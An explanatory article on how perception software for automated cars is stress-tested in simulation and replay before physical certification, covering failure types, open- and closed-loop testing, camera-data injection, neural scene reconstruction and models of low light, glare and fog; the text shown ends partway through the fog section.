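# Virtual adversarial testing of perception software before physical safety certification

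## What is a virtual adversarial test, and where does it come in certification?

Virtual adversarial testing uses computers to find the conditions that make a machine's perception software fail. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar, microphones or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of what surrounds a vehicle, train or robot. Testers feed it recorded or simulated sensor data, make the conditions steadily harder with darkness, glare, fog or obstruction, and compare its output with the correct answer. Manufacturers do this before track testing, and some of the results may later go to the authority that decides whether the machine is safe enough to sell. Most of the published work concerns road vehicles.

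### What the software puts out, and how it fails

In an automated car, the perception model (usually a trained neural network) finds and classifies objects in the sensor data, and a planning module uses the result to decide where to drive and when to brake. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call the information passed from one to the other a world model. It typically contains a list of objects, one for each road user, with properties such as class, position and speed. Not every system has such a list. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, distinguish modular systems from end-to-end ones, in which a single network maps sensor data straight to driving actions. A tester of an end-to-end system therefore has little to judge except how the car drives.

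A list of objects can be wrong in several ways, most plainly by missing an object. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, counts nine incidents involving Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the investigation was still open in July 2026.

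The opposite failure is a false object, often called a ghost or phantom. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers 347 reports that Daimler trucks may have braked with nothing apparent in front of them, 24 of which involved a crash. Daimler responded that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the trucks by about five miles per hour.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 misclassified her and was late to recognise that she was in its path. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to a reconstruction by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it changed the class to "other", alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and then changed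 it to "bicycle". It discarded her tracking history with each change, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. A test that checked only whether the software had detected something would have counted this as a success.

The software can also classify an object correctly but get its position or speed wrong. If heat or a knock shifts a camera slightly in its mount, every object will appear a few degrees off. If a model overestimates the distance to a stopped car, the planner will brake late.

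Some perception errors raise the risk of a collision more than others. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with a deliberate error in the object list. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, a blind region, an angular shift and delays of only about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A proportional error in distance brought the cars closer together but did not significantly raise those odds. Many errors are harmless. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored perception errors on two public driving datasets by the braking, steering or lost speed they would entail, and 65 to 93 percent fell below the chosen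 thresholds.

In the intersection study, Nascimento and colleagues used no perception model. They took the true positions from the simulator, corrupted them, and passed them to the control software. Their results therefore concern how a planner handles bad information, not how often fog or darkness would produce it. The planner was the system under test, meaning the exact software or hardware whose behaviour a test is meant to judge. Two tests can both be called perception testing but have different systems under test, so a result means little until the tester has identified the system.

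### The order of a test campaign

A test campaign starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is supposed to work. According to the NTSB, Uber allowed testing around Tempe at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, in most weather except heavy rain and snow, and with no restriction on lighting. Tests derived from that statement would have had to include unlit pedestrians at night but could have left out blizzards. A few runs should still cover conditions at the edge of the domain or just past it, because a system should detect when it can no longer perceive properly. This is largely NHTSA's concern about Tesla. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that its view had degraded, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

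Testers next need scenes with ground truth, the correct answer against which they compare the software's output. They can use log replay, which feeds data recorded on a real machine back into the software. The noise and reflections in this data are real, but somebody has to establish what was actually there. Hoss and colleagues describe two common methods: people draw labelled boxes around the objects afterwards, often with the help of dense lidar data, or the target vehicles carry high-precision satellite positioning during the recording. A simulator already holds the position of every object, so it provides the ground truth directly, but its sensor data is artificial.

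Testers add stresses to these scenes, then raise the severity. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) reports such a test of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The car approached a stopped ambulance in heavy rain 95 times, with the fog set anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of the simulator's maximum. Up to about 40 percent, fog made little difference. Beyond that, the software's estimate of the distance steadily worsened, and above about 60 percent Beck and colleagues expected crashes. Because the percentages are simulator settings and not metres of visibility, one cannot tell from them how thick real fog would have to be to make the car dangerous.

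Their other results are a reason not to choose stresses by intuition. Sun glare produced the safest stops, though one would expect it to be among the worst conditions. The distance estimates became much worse when the sun was at the car's right rear on an otherwise clear day, apparently because roadside pillars then threw shadows across the scene. Beck and colleagues found this by trying 333 positions of the sun.

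To judge the output, the evaluation program first pairs each reported object with the nearest real one within some limit, such as two metres. Unmatched real objects count as misses, and unmatched reported objects count as false detections. Judging whether a particular miss is dangerous is a separate and harder task.

Finally, the testers pick cases to repeat physically. A track test covers far fewer conditions than a simulation campaign. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested pedestrian detection on a closed course with cars travelling at 25 mph and one type of adult dummy crossing at a right angle, by day and by night, in ordinary and in high-visibility clothing. Testing 333 sun positions this way would be impractical. Testers use the virtual runs to help choose the few conditions worth testing on the track, then use the track results to check whether the virtual runs were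 right.

### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a car has recorded its approach to a pedestrian at dusk. A tester darkens the images and replays them through a new version of the perception model. The replay shows how far away the pedestrian is when the model first detects her, what class it assigns, and how far off its estimate of her position is. It cannot show whether the car would have stopped. Even if the new version detects her early and the planner commands full braking, the next image still shows her at the distance recorded on the original drive. This is called an open-loop test because the model's output does not change the inputs that follow.

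In a closed-loop test, the simulator uses the braking command to calculate the car's new speed and position, then generates the next image from there. This lets the tester see whether the test ends in a stop, a near miss or a collision. But the result also depends on models of the scene, the sensor, and the brakes and tyres.

Open-loop tests remain popular because they need few resources and compare software versions fairly. Every version can run on identical data, so any difference in the results must come from the software. In closed-loop tests, the versions start receiving different data as soon as one brakes a little earlier than another.

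Beck and colleagues offer an unusually clear comparison because they tested the same scenario, a car approaching a stopped vehicle, in three ways. In the open-loop version, the simulated car followed a fixed path and they recorded only the perception model's output. In the second, openpilot drove a simulated car. In the third, openpilot drove a real Toyota RAV4 on rollers. The simulator sent its images directly to the software and used the measured speed of the real wheels to move the car through the virtual scene.

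The two closed-loop versions gave different results. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or close to one, while the software-only runs showed little sign of danger. The simulated car had responded more sharply to commands than the real one did. So closing the loop does not guarantee realism, and here the software-only version missed the failure the testers were looking for.

In the fixed-path (open-loop) runs, the more the model overestimated distance in a given condition, the smaller the real car's safety margin was in that condition, with a correlation of −0.9. That correlation uses only nine averages, all from one car at low speed with its radar disabled, so it supports little more than using open-loop runs to pick out suspicious conditions. The scene tested is a serious safety concern. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026)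 reports that the regulator opened its investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles, but an open investigation does not establish that the perception model was at fault.

### Two senses of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" causes confusion because researchers use it in two senses. In one, the adversary is the tester, who selects ordinary conditions because they are hard, such as low sun, fog, a dirty lens or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. In the other, it is an attacker who alters a road sign or interferes with a sensor to deceive the machine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) counts weather, time of day, blocked views and deliberate vandalism all as adversarial driving scenarios. The 100 practitioners and researchers whom Liao and colleagues surveyed had both worries, but the survey lists more varied rare cases and better defences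 against attacks as separate needs.

A missed detection of the car ahead affects the planner in the same way whether fog or an attacker caused it. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated attacks that removed the car ahead from the perception output for a fraction of a second. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late, and some of the highway runs ended in collisions. A natural dropout of the same length would presumably have the same effect.

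Assessing the risk from fog requires a different argument from assessing the risk from an attack. A manufacturer can estimate how often its cars will meet fog of a given density, and can exclude the densest fog from the operational design domain. An attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it at will, so its rarity in normal traffic does not show that the risk is low. Engineers also tend to classify the two separately. Hoss and colleagues treat poor weather as a matter of "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm that a system causes when nothing in it has broken, and leave cybersecurity outside the main focus of their review.

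### Development tests and certification evidence

Testers start with virtual tests because deliberately blinding a car in real traffic would be, as Nascimento and colleagues put it, excessively risky. Track time and prototypes also cost money. A simulator can reproduce the same dusk in every test, which is impossible on a real road, and can create a rare combination of conditions on demand, without waiting for it to occur over billions of miles of driving.

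Developers test to find faults and fix them, so a crude simulator is good enough if it finds some. A false alarm wastes an afternoon of an engineer's time. Developers can also train the perception model on the scenes in which it failed, which is often the quickest fix.

Evidence for a certifier has a different job. It has to support a claim about one version of the product, within a stated operational design domain, to people who did not build it. In type approval, where an authority decides that a product type meets the rules and may be sold, those people are the authority and the technical experts who work for it. Hoss and colleagues summarise four conditions from an industry white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, for perception tests that are to count as validation:

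- The developer must have validated the hardware and software that replay the recordings.
- The scenes must cover the operational design domain and be numerous enough for the statistics.
- The ground truth must be good enough for the purpose.
- The test scenes must be separate from those used in development.

Once engineers have trained a model on a scene it failed, passing that scene is no longer much evidence that it will handle similar scenes outside its training data. An adversarial search also produces a biased sample because it deliberately seeks out difficult conditions. It can prove that a failure exists, but the share of runs that failed does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

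Groenewald, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying a Synthetic Environment for CAV Validation and Verification*, argued that simulators would themselves need validation and certification before anyone could use them to certify a vehicle. The UN's new regulations for automated driving systems now require manufacturers to make sure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

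Even a credible simulator does not replace physical testing. Sensors interact with the real world in ways that are hard to reproduce, so Hoss and colleagues consider real-world perception tests indispensable. The RAV4 on its rollers shows that a simulation can also misrepresent how promptly a car brakes. The UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for virtual, track and real-world tests together, along with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Negotiators are still discussing whether a virtual test may ever replace a required physical one. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the UN working groups, lists credibility levels and safety margins among the unresolved points.

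## How are recorded sensor images fed to the software?

In every virtual test that uses images, testers feed them to the software at some point between the camera lens and the perception model. The test does not cover anything before that point, so feeding images in midway cannot reveal a fault in the lens. The choice of entry point is therefore part of defining the system under test.

### From the scene to the perception model

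A lens focuses light onto an image sensor, a chip whose pixels turn the light into electrical charge and then into numbers called raw data. Each pixel sits behind a colour filter, so it measures only one colour. In the simplest arrangement described in Siemens' *Camera Recording Tips for Autonomous and Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, the raw data travels over a fast serial cable to the electronic control unit, the production computer built into the car. An image processor there fills in the missing colours, corrects the brightness and passes finished images to the perception model. A slower link carries settings such as exposure time back to the image sensor. Some cameras contain their own image processor, and "smart" cameras contain the perception model as well.

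| Where test images enter | Usual method | Real parts left untested |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens | A screen facing the camera | None in the camera, though the screen replaces real light |
| After the image sensor, as raw data | Replay or rendering into the production computer | Lens and image sensor |
| After the image processor, as finished images | Log replay or simulation on an ordinary computer | Lens, image sensor, cable, image processor, exposure control and production computer |

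Some simulations skip images altogether and give the planner a corrupted object list, as Nascimento and colleagues did at their simulated intersection.

Engineers name test set-ups after the real parts they include. Software-in-the-loop tests run the software without the car's hardware. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add the production computer or another real component, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests add the whole car. Despite the name, a hardware-in-the-loop test that replays a recording is still an open-loop test.

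In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested at all three levels, using 72 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and missing lidar points. They first corrupted recordings offline. Next they replayed recordings on the computers of a Volkswagen Passat, adding the corruption during playback to see which kinds ran fast enough. Finally they drove the Passat along a public street while a program intercepted the live sensor data, corrupted it and passed it on. Some camera corruptions that had looked mild on recordings made the moving car leave its lane. The levels do not match exactly, because detailed physical models of lidar in fog and snow ran too slowly for live use, and the team replaced them with simpler ones that delete points at random, distant ones most often.

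### Log replay in software

The cheapest method is log replay on an ordinary computer, in which a program passes the stored frames to the perception model in order. Many replays can run at once, but they test little besides the perception model.

The quality of the recording limits the test. Siemens advises against compression, partly because engineers may want to reuse the data to try out a different sensor. It estimates that eight hours of uncompressed recording from one camera takes up about 10 terabytes. Lambertenghi and colleagues count JPEG compression among their image corruptions, so a tester who replays compressed video may be adding a stress unintentionally. Engineers can also run a new version of the image processor on raw data, whereas in a finished image the old processor has already set the colour and contrast.

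Replay also has to keep the sensors synchronized. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres a second, so if a camera image's timestamp is wrong by 50 milliseconds, the camera and lidar will give distances to a parked car that differ by 1.5 metres. Recording systems therefore timestamp all the data from a shared clock, for which Siemens recommends standards such as IEEE 1588. Replay on an ordinary computer can also hide the fact that a model is too slow, because the computer can hold back each frame until the model has finished the last one, while in a moving car new frames keep arriving.

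Testers can also introduce timing faults on purpose. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop rig that delays sensor timestamps and treats a frame as dropped once the delay exceeds what the perception model tolerates. The rig also alters each sensor's position and orientation values to imitate a misaligned sensor.

A real change of camera is harder to handle. Next year's car model might have its camera 20 centimetres higher, with a wider lens. Cropping and warping the old frames can imitate a narrower lens or a small rotation, but can't recover what was outside the old field of view or hidden behind a van that the higher camera would see over. A pedestrian's labelled position on the road would still be correct, but the box drawn around her in the old image would no longer fit.

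### Replay into the production computer

To include the production computer in the test, testers disconnect the camera and send recorded raw data through its cable. This tests the image processor, the production chip and its timing as well as the perception model.

Replaying a plain recording usually fails, though, because the computer checks incoming frames so that it can detect a broken camera quickly and return control to the driver. NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), from a company that sells test equipment, lists the usual safeguards, including checksums, frame counters and a copy of the sensor's settings inside each image. When the checks fail, the computer shuts down the driving function. The traditional remedy is "HIL-mode", a special build of the software with this monitoring switched off. The test then covers neither the monitoring nor the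 build that customers will drive with. This matters little to a developer looking for missed pedestrians, but it matters more in certification because the evidence has to concern the product on sale.

Recordings also go out of date. In *Validating perception and sensor fusion using reliable hardware-based data reprocessing*, a conference talk from the equipment maker dSPACE, Hordys (2025) warned that testers must adapt recordings substantially after software and hardware updates, changes to the car's internal network or new security protection on its messages. A mistake in the adaptation could look like a perception failure or conceal one. Hordys therefore wanted the replay system itself validated, a condition that Hoss and colleagues also listed.

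### Why a recording cannot follow exposure commands

For example, a car's camera may have recorded the exit from a tunnel while the software in use at the time shortened its exposure over a few frames. When the recording is replayed, a new software version measures the same glare and commands an even shorter exposure, but the next frame still has its recorded brightness. The software sends another correction, again with no effect, and may continue until it reaches the end of its exposure range. The settings stored in the frames also no longer match the commands, which the monitoring can treat as a camera fault.

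Stress tests have the same problem. A tester might darken a recording to imitate dusk, but a real camera at dusk would use a longer exposure and more gain (electronic amplification of the signal). Its image would be brighter than the darkened one, with more blur and noise. The perception model may therefore fail on an image that its camera would never have produced.

An image sensor emulator takes the sensor's place on the cable. It receives the exposure and gain commands, applies them to the next frame, adds the matching settings, counter and checksum, and sends the frame when the real sensor would have sent it. NI's version also supplies brightness statistics and temperature readings. This lets the production software run unmodified, although the recorded drive remains open-loop.

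A camera emulator has little time to supply each image. In *Systematic Hardware Integration Testing for Smart Video-based Medical Device Prototypes* (2025), a programmable chip emulates the tiny camera in a medical capsule. At the shortest exposure setting, the real camera starts sending an image 11,520 clock cycles after it leaves its idle state, or about 0.15 milliseconds with a 75 MHz clock. The frame rate can also vary, so the emulator has to fetch the right image on demand.

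Calculating the new image is easier. Raw pixel values are proportional to exposure time, as *Neural Camera Simulators* (2021) explains, so half the exposure gives half the value. Other images need an extra step, because the camera's response function, *f*, turns light into pixel values in a way that may not be proportional. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, reverse the function, scale the light and apply the function again:

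new image = *f*( (new exposure ÷ recorded exposure) × *f*⁻¹(recorded image) )

Researchers carried cameras through Quebec forests in a backpack, with the cameras cycling through six exposures from 1 to 32 milliseconds. To produce a 9-millisecond image, their program takes the 16-millisecond frame and multiplies the light by 9/16. Scaling down keeps the noise low. If too many pixels in that frame are pure white or pure black, the program scales up the 8-millisecond frame instead. In static scenes, the resulting images differed from real ones by less than 1.78 percent (root-mean-square error).

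No formula can recover the true brightness of a pure white pixel, which could be anything above the sensor's maximum. Scaling also leaves motion blur unchanged, so a 16-millisecond frame scaled to simulate a 9-millisecond exposure has too much blur. The six-exposure cycle would not transfer easily to a car either. It gives 3.66 complete sets a second, which suited a walking pace of about 2 km/h, but a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly four metres between sets.

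According to NI, modern car sensors can combine several readings from one exposure into a 20-bit value, which captures a wider range of brightness. They may compress this value to 12 or 16 bits before sending it. An emulator working from a recording can only use the brightness range preserved in that recording.

### A real camera facing a screen

Testers can play a recording or a simulation on a screen in front of the camera, often inside a dark box. The camera responds to exposure commands, and testers do not have to emulate its sensor. This method tests the whole chain from the lens to the software, and it works on a finished car even if the tester does not know its internal design.

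When a camera films recorded images on a screen, the screen is the main limit. In an interview with AutoSens, which runs a conference on vehicle sensors, the test-systems manager Marc Haselhoff described several problems. A display cannot reproduce the contrast of real sunlight. Its pixels take time to change, which can leave ghost images and even cause phantom braking. If the display is not synchronized with the camera, one captured image can contain shifted strips of two or three others. Haselhoff was promoting the rival method, direct injection of raw data, but conceded that screens work surprisingly well for checking basic functions. He objected to using them for performance tests and type approval.

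A car can also react correctly to a screen for the wrong reason. In *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method* (2024), Langer, Bauder and colleagues fixed a tablet over the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and played night-driving scenes. The car switched off its high beam, as it should for an approaching vehicle. But plain coloured images could also trigger this reaction, and data from the car's internal network supported the conclusion that it was responding to brightness without identifying any road users. The method did not work on a Volkswagen T-Cross, whose self-diagnosis reported a fault. A tester needs the perception model's output as well as the car's reaction to claim that the car recognised something on a screen.

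### Rendered scenes

A renderer uses a three-dimensional model of the road to calculate the light that reaches a virtual camera. A sensor model then turns that light into an image. The result can go to the software as finished images or to the production computer as raw data.

Exposure is much less of a problem with a simulator, because it can calculate each image afresh. Vector's *Injection of Virtual Images* advertises a set-up in which the production computer sends gain commands back to the camera model and driving commands to the simulated car. *ISETHDR* (2024) matches its lens and image sensor models to real automotive parts in order to study how headlight flare hides other road users at night. Its scenes are static, though its developers are working on video.

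The main limit is that the scene is artificial, and it may differ from a real one in ways that affect a neural network but are not obvious to a person. Haselhoff said that even experienced engineers cannot always pinpoint what makes a 3D object unrealistic for the perception model.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that steers from camera images. The network drove a real car along a 450-metre street in Munich three times without failing. In a copy of the street in the simulator CARLA, it failed all three times within the first quarter of the route. The team then kept the copy but replaced CARLA's images with ones reconstructed from the real recording, and the network completed all three runs. But the simulated car was outside the expected driving corridor for about two-thirds of the run, by half a metre on average. The experiment was also very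 small, with parked cars, no moving traffic and a fixed speed of 20 km/h.

### How neural reconstruction creates new viewpoints

Jannussi and colleagues used Gaussian splatting, a common form of neural reconstruction. It represents the street as many soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. A program renders the blobs from the recorded camera positions, compares the result with the recorded frames and adjusts the blobs until the two match. It can then render the street from new camera positions.

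Moving objects have to be modeled separately, or they would smear across the scene. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the carmaker Li Auto, describes separate layers for the background, the road, vehicles and pedestrians, plus the sky. Labels from the recording supply the path of each moving object. Objects come out blurred or doubled if the labels are wrong or the camera and lidar are slightly misaligned. NVIDIA's software can correct the sensor positions and object paths while it fits the scene. If it does, the tester should take the ground truth from the corrected paths.

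Fitting one scene with NVIDIA's standard method, NuRec, takes about 75 minutes. *Instant NuRec* (2026) uses a trained network to predict all the blobs at once, which takes about 1.5 seconds for a clip of 10 to 20 seconds. Quality is modestly lower. NVIDIA's object detector had a precision (the share of its detections that were right) of 0.970 and a recall (the share of real objects it found) of 0.955 on new viewpoints from the slow reconstructions, compared with 0.955 and 0.940 with the better of two fast versions.

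Unlike log replay, a reconstruction can also show the street from a new camera position, such as a higher mount on next year's vehicle. It works best near the original path, and NVIDIA's examples move the camera three metres sideways. Further away, gaps appear in areas the original cameras did not record. Generative AI can fill these gaps, but NVIDIA warns that its own repair tool usually lowers measured image quality and results on later tasks unless engineers retrain it for the cameras in use, even though the repaired images look better. The fast method also simplifies motion too much to capture a pedestrian's moving limbs, which is a weakness when testing pedestrian detection.

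Reconstruction does not remove the exposure problem either. *Instant NuRec* both takes in and renders finished colour images, so a test built on it normally bypasses the image sensor and its exposure control. The reconstructed scene also keeps the lighting of the original recording, so changing noon to dusk needs further modelling.

### Closed-loop tests in AlpaSim

New viewpoints make closed-loop tests possible with recorded scenes. If the software steers half a metre to the left of the original path, the renderer can show the street from there.

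*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, as a small central program that exchanges messages with separate services for rendering, driving and physics. Testers can replace one service without rebuilding the others. For *OmniDreams*, NVIDIA replaced the scene reconstruction built from camera recordings with a generative model that creates the video as the car drives, because a reconstruction depends heavily on what the original cameras captured.

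A public competition now uses AlpaSim. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by KE:SAI, one of the organisers, describes thousands of unpublished test scenes from ten countries. Entries must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so the competition exposes slow software that log replay can miss. An earlier benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned path over a few seconds without letting the software replan.

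NAVSIM and AlpaSim can rank the same software very differently. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) tested several driving models in 433 AlpaSim scenes, resampling the camera images to suit each model. DrivoR scored 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, above py123d_garage's 88.6, but only 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim, where py123d_garage scored 0.774. The developers of py123d_garage had trained it in AlpaSim, however, which probably explains part of the gap.

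A run in AlpaSim can fail for reasons other than perception. The standard openpilot model scored zero in 247 of the 433 scenes, but it does not accept a route and cannot turn at intersections. When Gao and colleagues passed their own adapted model's plan directly to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes because the plan required more braking than the brakes could deliver and the controller steered to make up the difference.

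Another limit is that the other road users in these tests repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind does not slow down. The scoring ignores collisions that are not the tested car's fault, which removes some unfair results. But a pedestrian who crossed because the original car had stopped will still step out even if the tested car has not stopped.

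## How are light, temperature, weather and sound added to a test?

Testers should add each stress at the point where it would act on a real sensor. Fog lies between the object and the camera, dirt sits on the lens, and heat adds noise inside the image sensor. A hot processor delays the result without changing the image. Testers can add these effects to a recording or calculate them as part of a rendered scene, and both methods require a sensor model.

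### Classes of sensor model

ISO's *Passenger cars — Simulation model classification* (2025), a draft standard, sorts sensor models into four classes by design:

- An ideal model reports every object in its field of view exactly where it is, even one hidden behind another.
- A phenomenological model starts from the same list but removes objects that are hidden, or too far away to see in the fog.
- A statistical model uses measurements from a real sensor to produce the most probable output for the conditions.
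- A physical model calculates the light itself, often with separate parts for the lens, photodiode and amplifier.

A sensor model that outputs an object list can help to test only a planner, because perception software needs images, lidar points or other raw data. The draft standard gives each sensor model a code that describes its inputs, outputs and design, but this edition does not classify models by the sensor effects they include. A camera model can therefore be classed as physical without simulating lens flare, so testers have to ask for a list of effects as well as the class.

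Even a careful physical model is only approximate. In *VIVID*, a German-Japanese project on virtual validation, Aust, Amano and colleagues (2023) found that the brightness of simulated and real camera images agreed to within about 20 percent. Their real measurements in a vehicle also varied by 20 percent, so they considered closer agreement unrealistic.

### Low light

During an exposure, each pixel collects electrons knocked loose by incoming light. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels facing the same grey wall will collect slightly different numbers of electrons. If the average is *N* electrons, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is √*N*. This photon noise is 100 electrons, or 1 percent, for a signal of 10,000 electrons, and 10 electrons, or 10 percent, for a signal of 100. The electronics add readout noise, which does not shrink as the scene gets darker.

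A tester might imitate dusk by dividing a bright image by 100. A pixel with 10,000 electrons and noise of 100 electrons then becomes one with 100 electrons and noise of 1, but a real pixel at that light level would have noise of 10. The darkened image has only a tenth of the noise it should, so the program has to add the rest.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested how much this matters to a person detector. They converted raw photographs into electron counts using the relation

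pixel value = gain × electrons + black level + readout noise

where the black level is the value that the camera records without any light. They then reduced the counts, gave them the right noise for the new light level and converted them back. The detector's scores on these images were consistently closer to its scores on real low-light photographs than when they simply dimmed each pixel. At the strictest settings for how well a detection had to overlap the real person, both methods differed from the real photographs. One possible reason is that people label dark photographs less precisely.

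The detector's scores on the real photographs hardly changed with the light level. However, fewer than 100 of the people in them had an average below 100 electrons per pixel, which was too few to show that the detector was robust in low light. Pais and colleagues then darkened 500 well-lit examples step by step. Mean average precision (mAP), a common detection score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.30 at 1,000 electrons to 0.10 or less at 10. The detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons. The researchers did not raise the gain to compensate, as a real camera normally would, so these figures do not give the limit for a working camera.

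The natural unit for a light test is lux, which measures the light falling on a surface. The number of electrons that one lux produces in a camera's sensor depends on the object's reflectance, the lens, the exposure time and the pixel size. A tester who darkens images by reducing the electron count therefore needs measurements from the actual camera to express the light levels in lux.

Noise also has to be added to the raw data, before the image processor runs. In raw data, each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. The image processor mixes neighbouring pixels to fill in the colours each pixel did not record, and usually smooths the result and brightens the shadows. This turns single-pixel noise into coloured blotches several pixels wide. Noise added to a finished image stays as fine speckle, which the real camera would not have produced, and the perception model may react to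 it differently.

### Why a darkened daytime image is not a night image

A darkened photograph with the right noise added can imitate a dimmer day, but at night the light also comes from different places. Headlights may brightly light a pedestrian's legs and leave her head in the dark, or she may be a silhouette against a shop window. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise artificially darkened images for leaving out changes in vehicle and street lighting. Darkening also cannot restore detail lost in clipped highlights. If a white van and the sky behind it are both pure white in the original, they turn the same grey.

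*Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from one daytime photograph. Neural networks estimate the distance, orientation and material of each visible surface, and mark the lamps and windows that could light up. The program removes the sun, switches on a random selection of lamps and traces the light around the scene. It then sets the exposure and adds glare and noise. Finding the lamps takes a lot of preparation. For an earlier version, *NPSim* (2023), Zhang defined 21 types of unlit light source and marked them by hand.

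The method still leaves out much of a real night. Its estimates of shininess were too poor to use, so all surfaces in the scenes are matt, and a wet road shows no bright streaks under oncoming headlights. The steps after ray tracing also omit motion blur, which Tzevelekakis and colleagues list among the main effects of night on a camera.

They also used their images to adapt a model that labels every pixel of a night scene. The model scored 63.0 percent on real night images, compared with 63.4 percent when it was adapted with a simpler method's images, which looked much less realistic. They suspect that their images were so dark that some labels carried over from daytime referred to things that were no longer visible. The same problem affects tests, since a pedestrian labelled in a daytime image may be impossible to see once the image is darkened.

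Testers can check such methods by darkening a daytime image and comparing it with a real night image taken from the same place. Wang and colleagues collected 9,538 pairs of day and night images, each pair taken within centimetres of the same position, by having an automated car repeat its routes on a closed 69-acre site under 12 arrangements of street lamps and vehicle lights. The camera took ten frames a second by day but only six at night, to allow a longer exposure, so replaying darkened daytime video at its original rate would give the software more frames than it would get at night. The labels cover only cars. The test vehicle drove at about 9 mph, partly to avoid motion blur, so the pairs cannot show how badly night images blur at normal speeds.

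### Glare and saturation

*DeLux* (2026) distinguishes three effects of bright light. Glare covers part of the image in haze or rays. Lens flare consists of ghosts and streaks from reflections inside the lens. Overexposure saturates pixels and hides detail. Haze forms when stray light scatters off imperfect lens surfaces and coatings (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, 2025).

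To simulate haze, a program can use a glare spread function, which gives the share of a light source's brightness that lands on each of the other pixels. Even a millionth can matter. If a headlamp is a million times brighter than a dark coat, and the lens scatters a millionth of the lamp's brightness onto each pixel showing the coat, half of the light in those pixels is glare, which halves the contrast.

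The program has to apply this function before it clips the bright pixels. In a finished image, a headlamp and a white shirt may both have the maximum value, 255, and scattering a millionth of 255 would have no visible effect. Simulating glare therefore requires a rendered scene or a recording with a very wide brightness range.

Flare is more complicated because it depends on the lens design. According to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), early simulations pasted rings and halos along a line from the light source to the centre of the image, while current methods model the lens physically. Most research has used still images and steady lamps. *PaniCar* (2025) examined the flashing lights of emergency vehicles and found that they cause problems for detectors, which tracking objects between frames did not solve. Flare tests should therefore include video with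 flashing lights.

A test report can specify the strength of glare by giving the amount of light reaching the lens, in lux, and the angle of the source. But a simulation of a clean lens leaves out scratches, grease and the windscreen, which scatter more light.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light from an object away from the camera, and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Programs usually calculate both effects with Koschmieder's law, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, write as:

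*I* = *J·t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

- *I* is the pixel's value in the foggy image.
- *J* is its value in the clear image.
- *A* is the atmospheric light, meaning the brightness and colour of the fog itself.
- *t* is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- *d* is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- *β* is the attenuation coefficient per metre, which is larger in thicker fog.

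The unit for a fog test is metres of visibility, defined here as the distance at which *t* falls to 5 percent. This makes *β* about 3 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 50 metres, *β* is 0.06 per metre, so:

- At 25 metres, *t* = exp(−0.06 × 25) = exp(−1.5), or about 22 percent.
- At 50 metres, *t* = exp(−0.06 × 50) = exp(−3), or about 5 percent.

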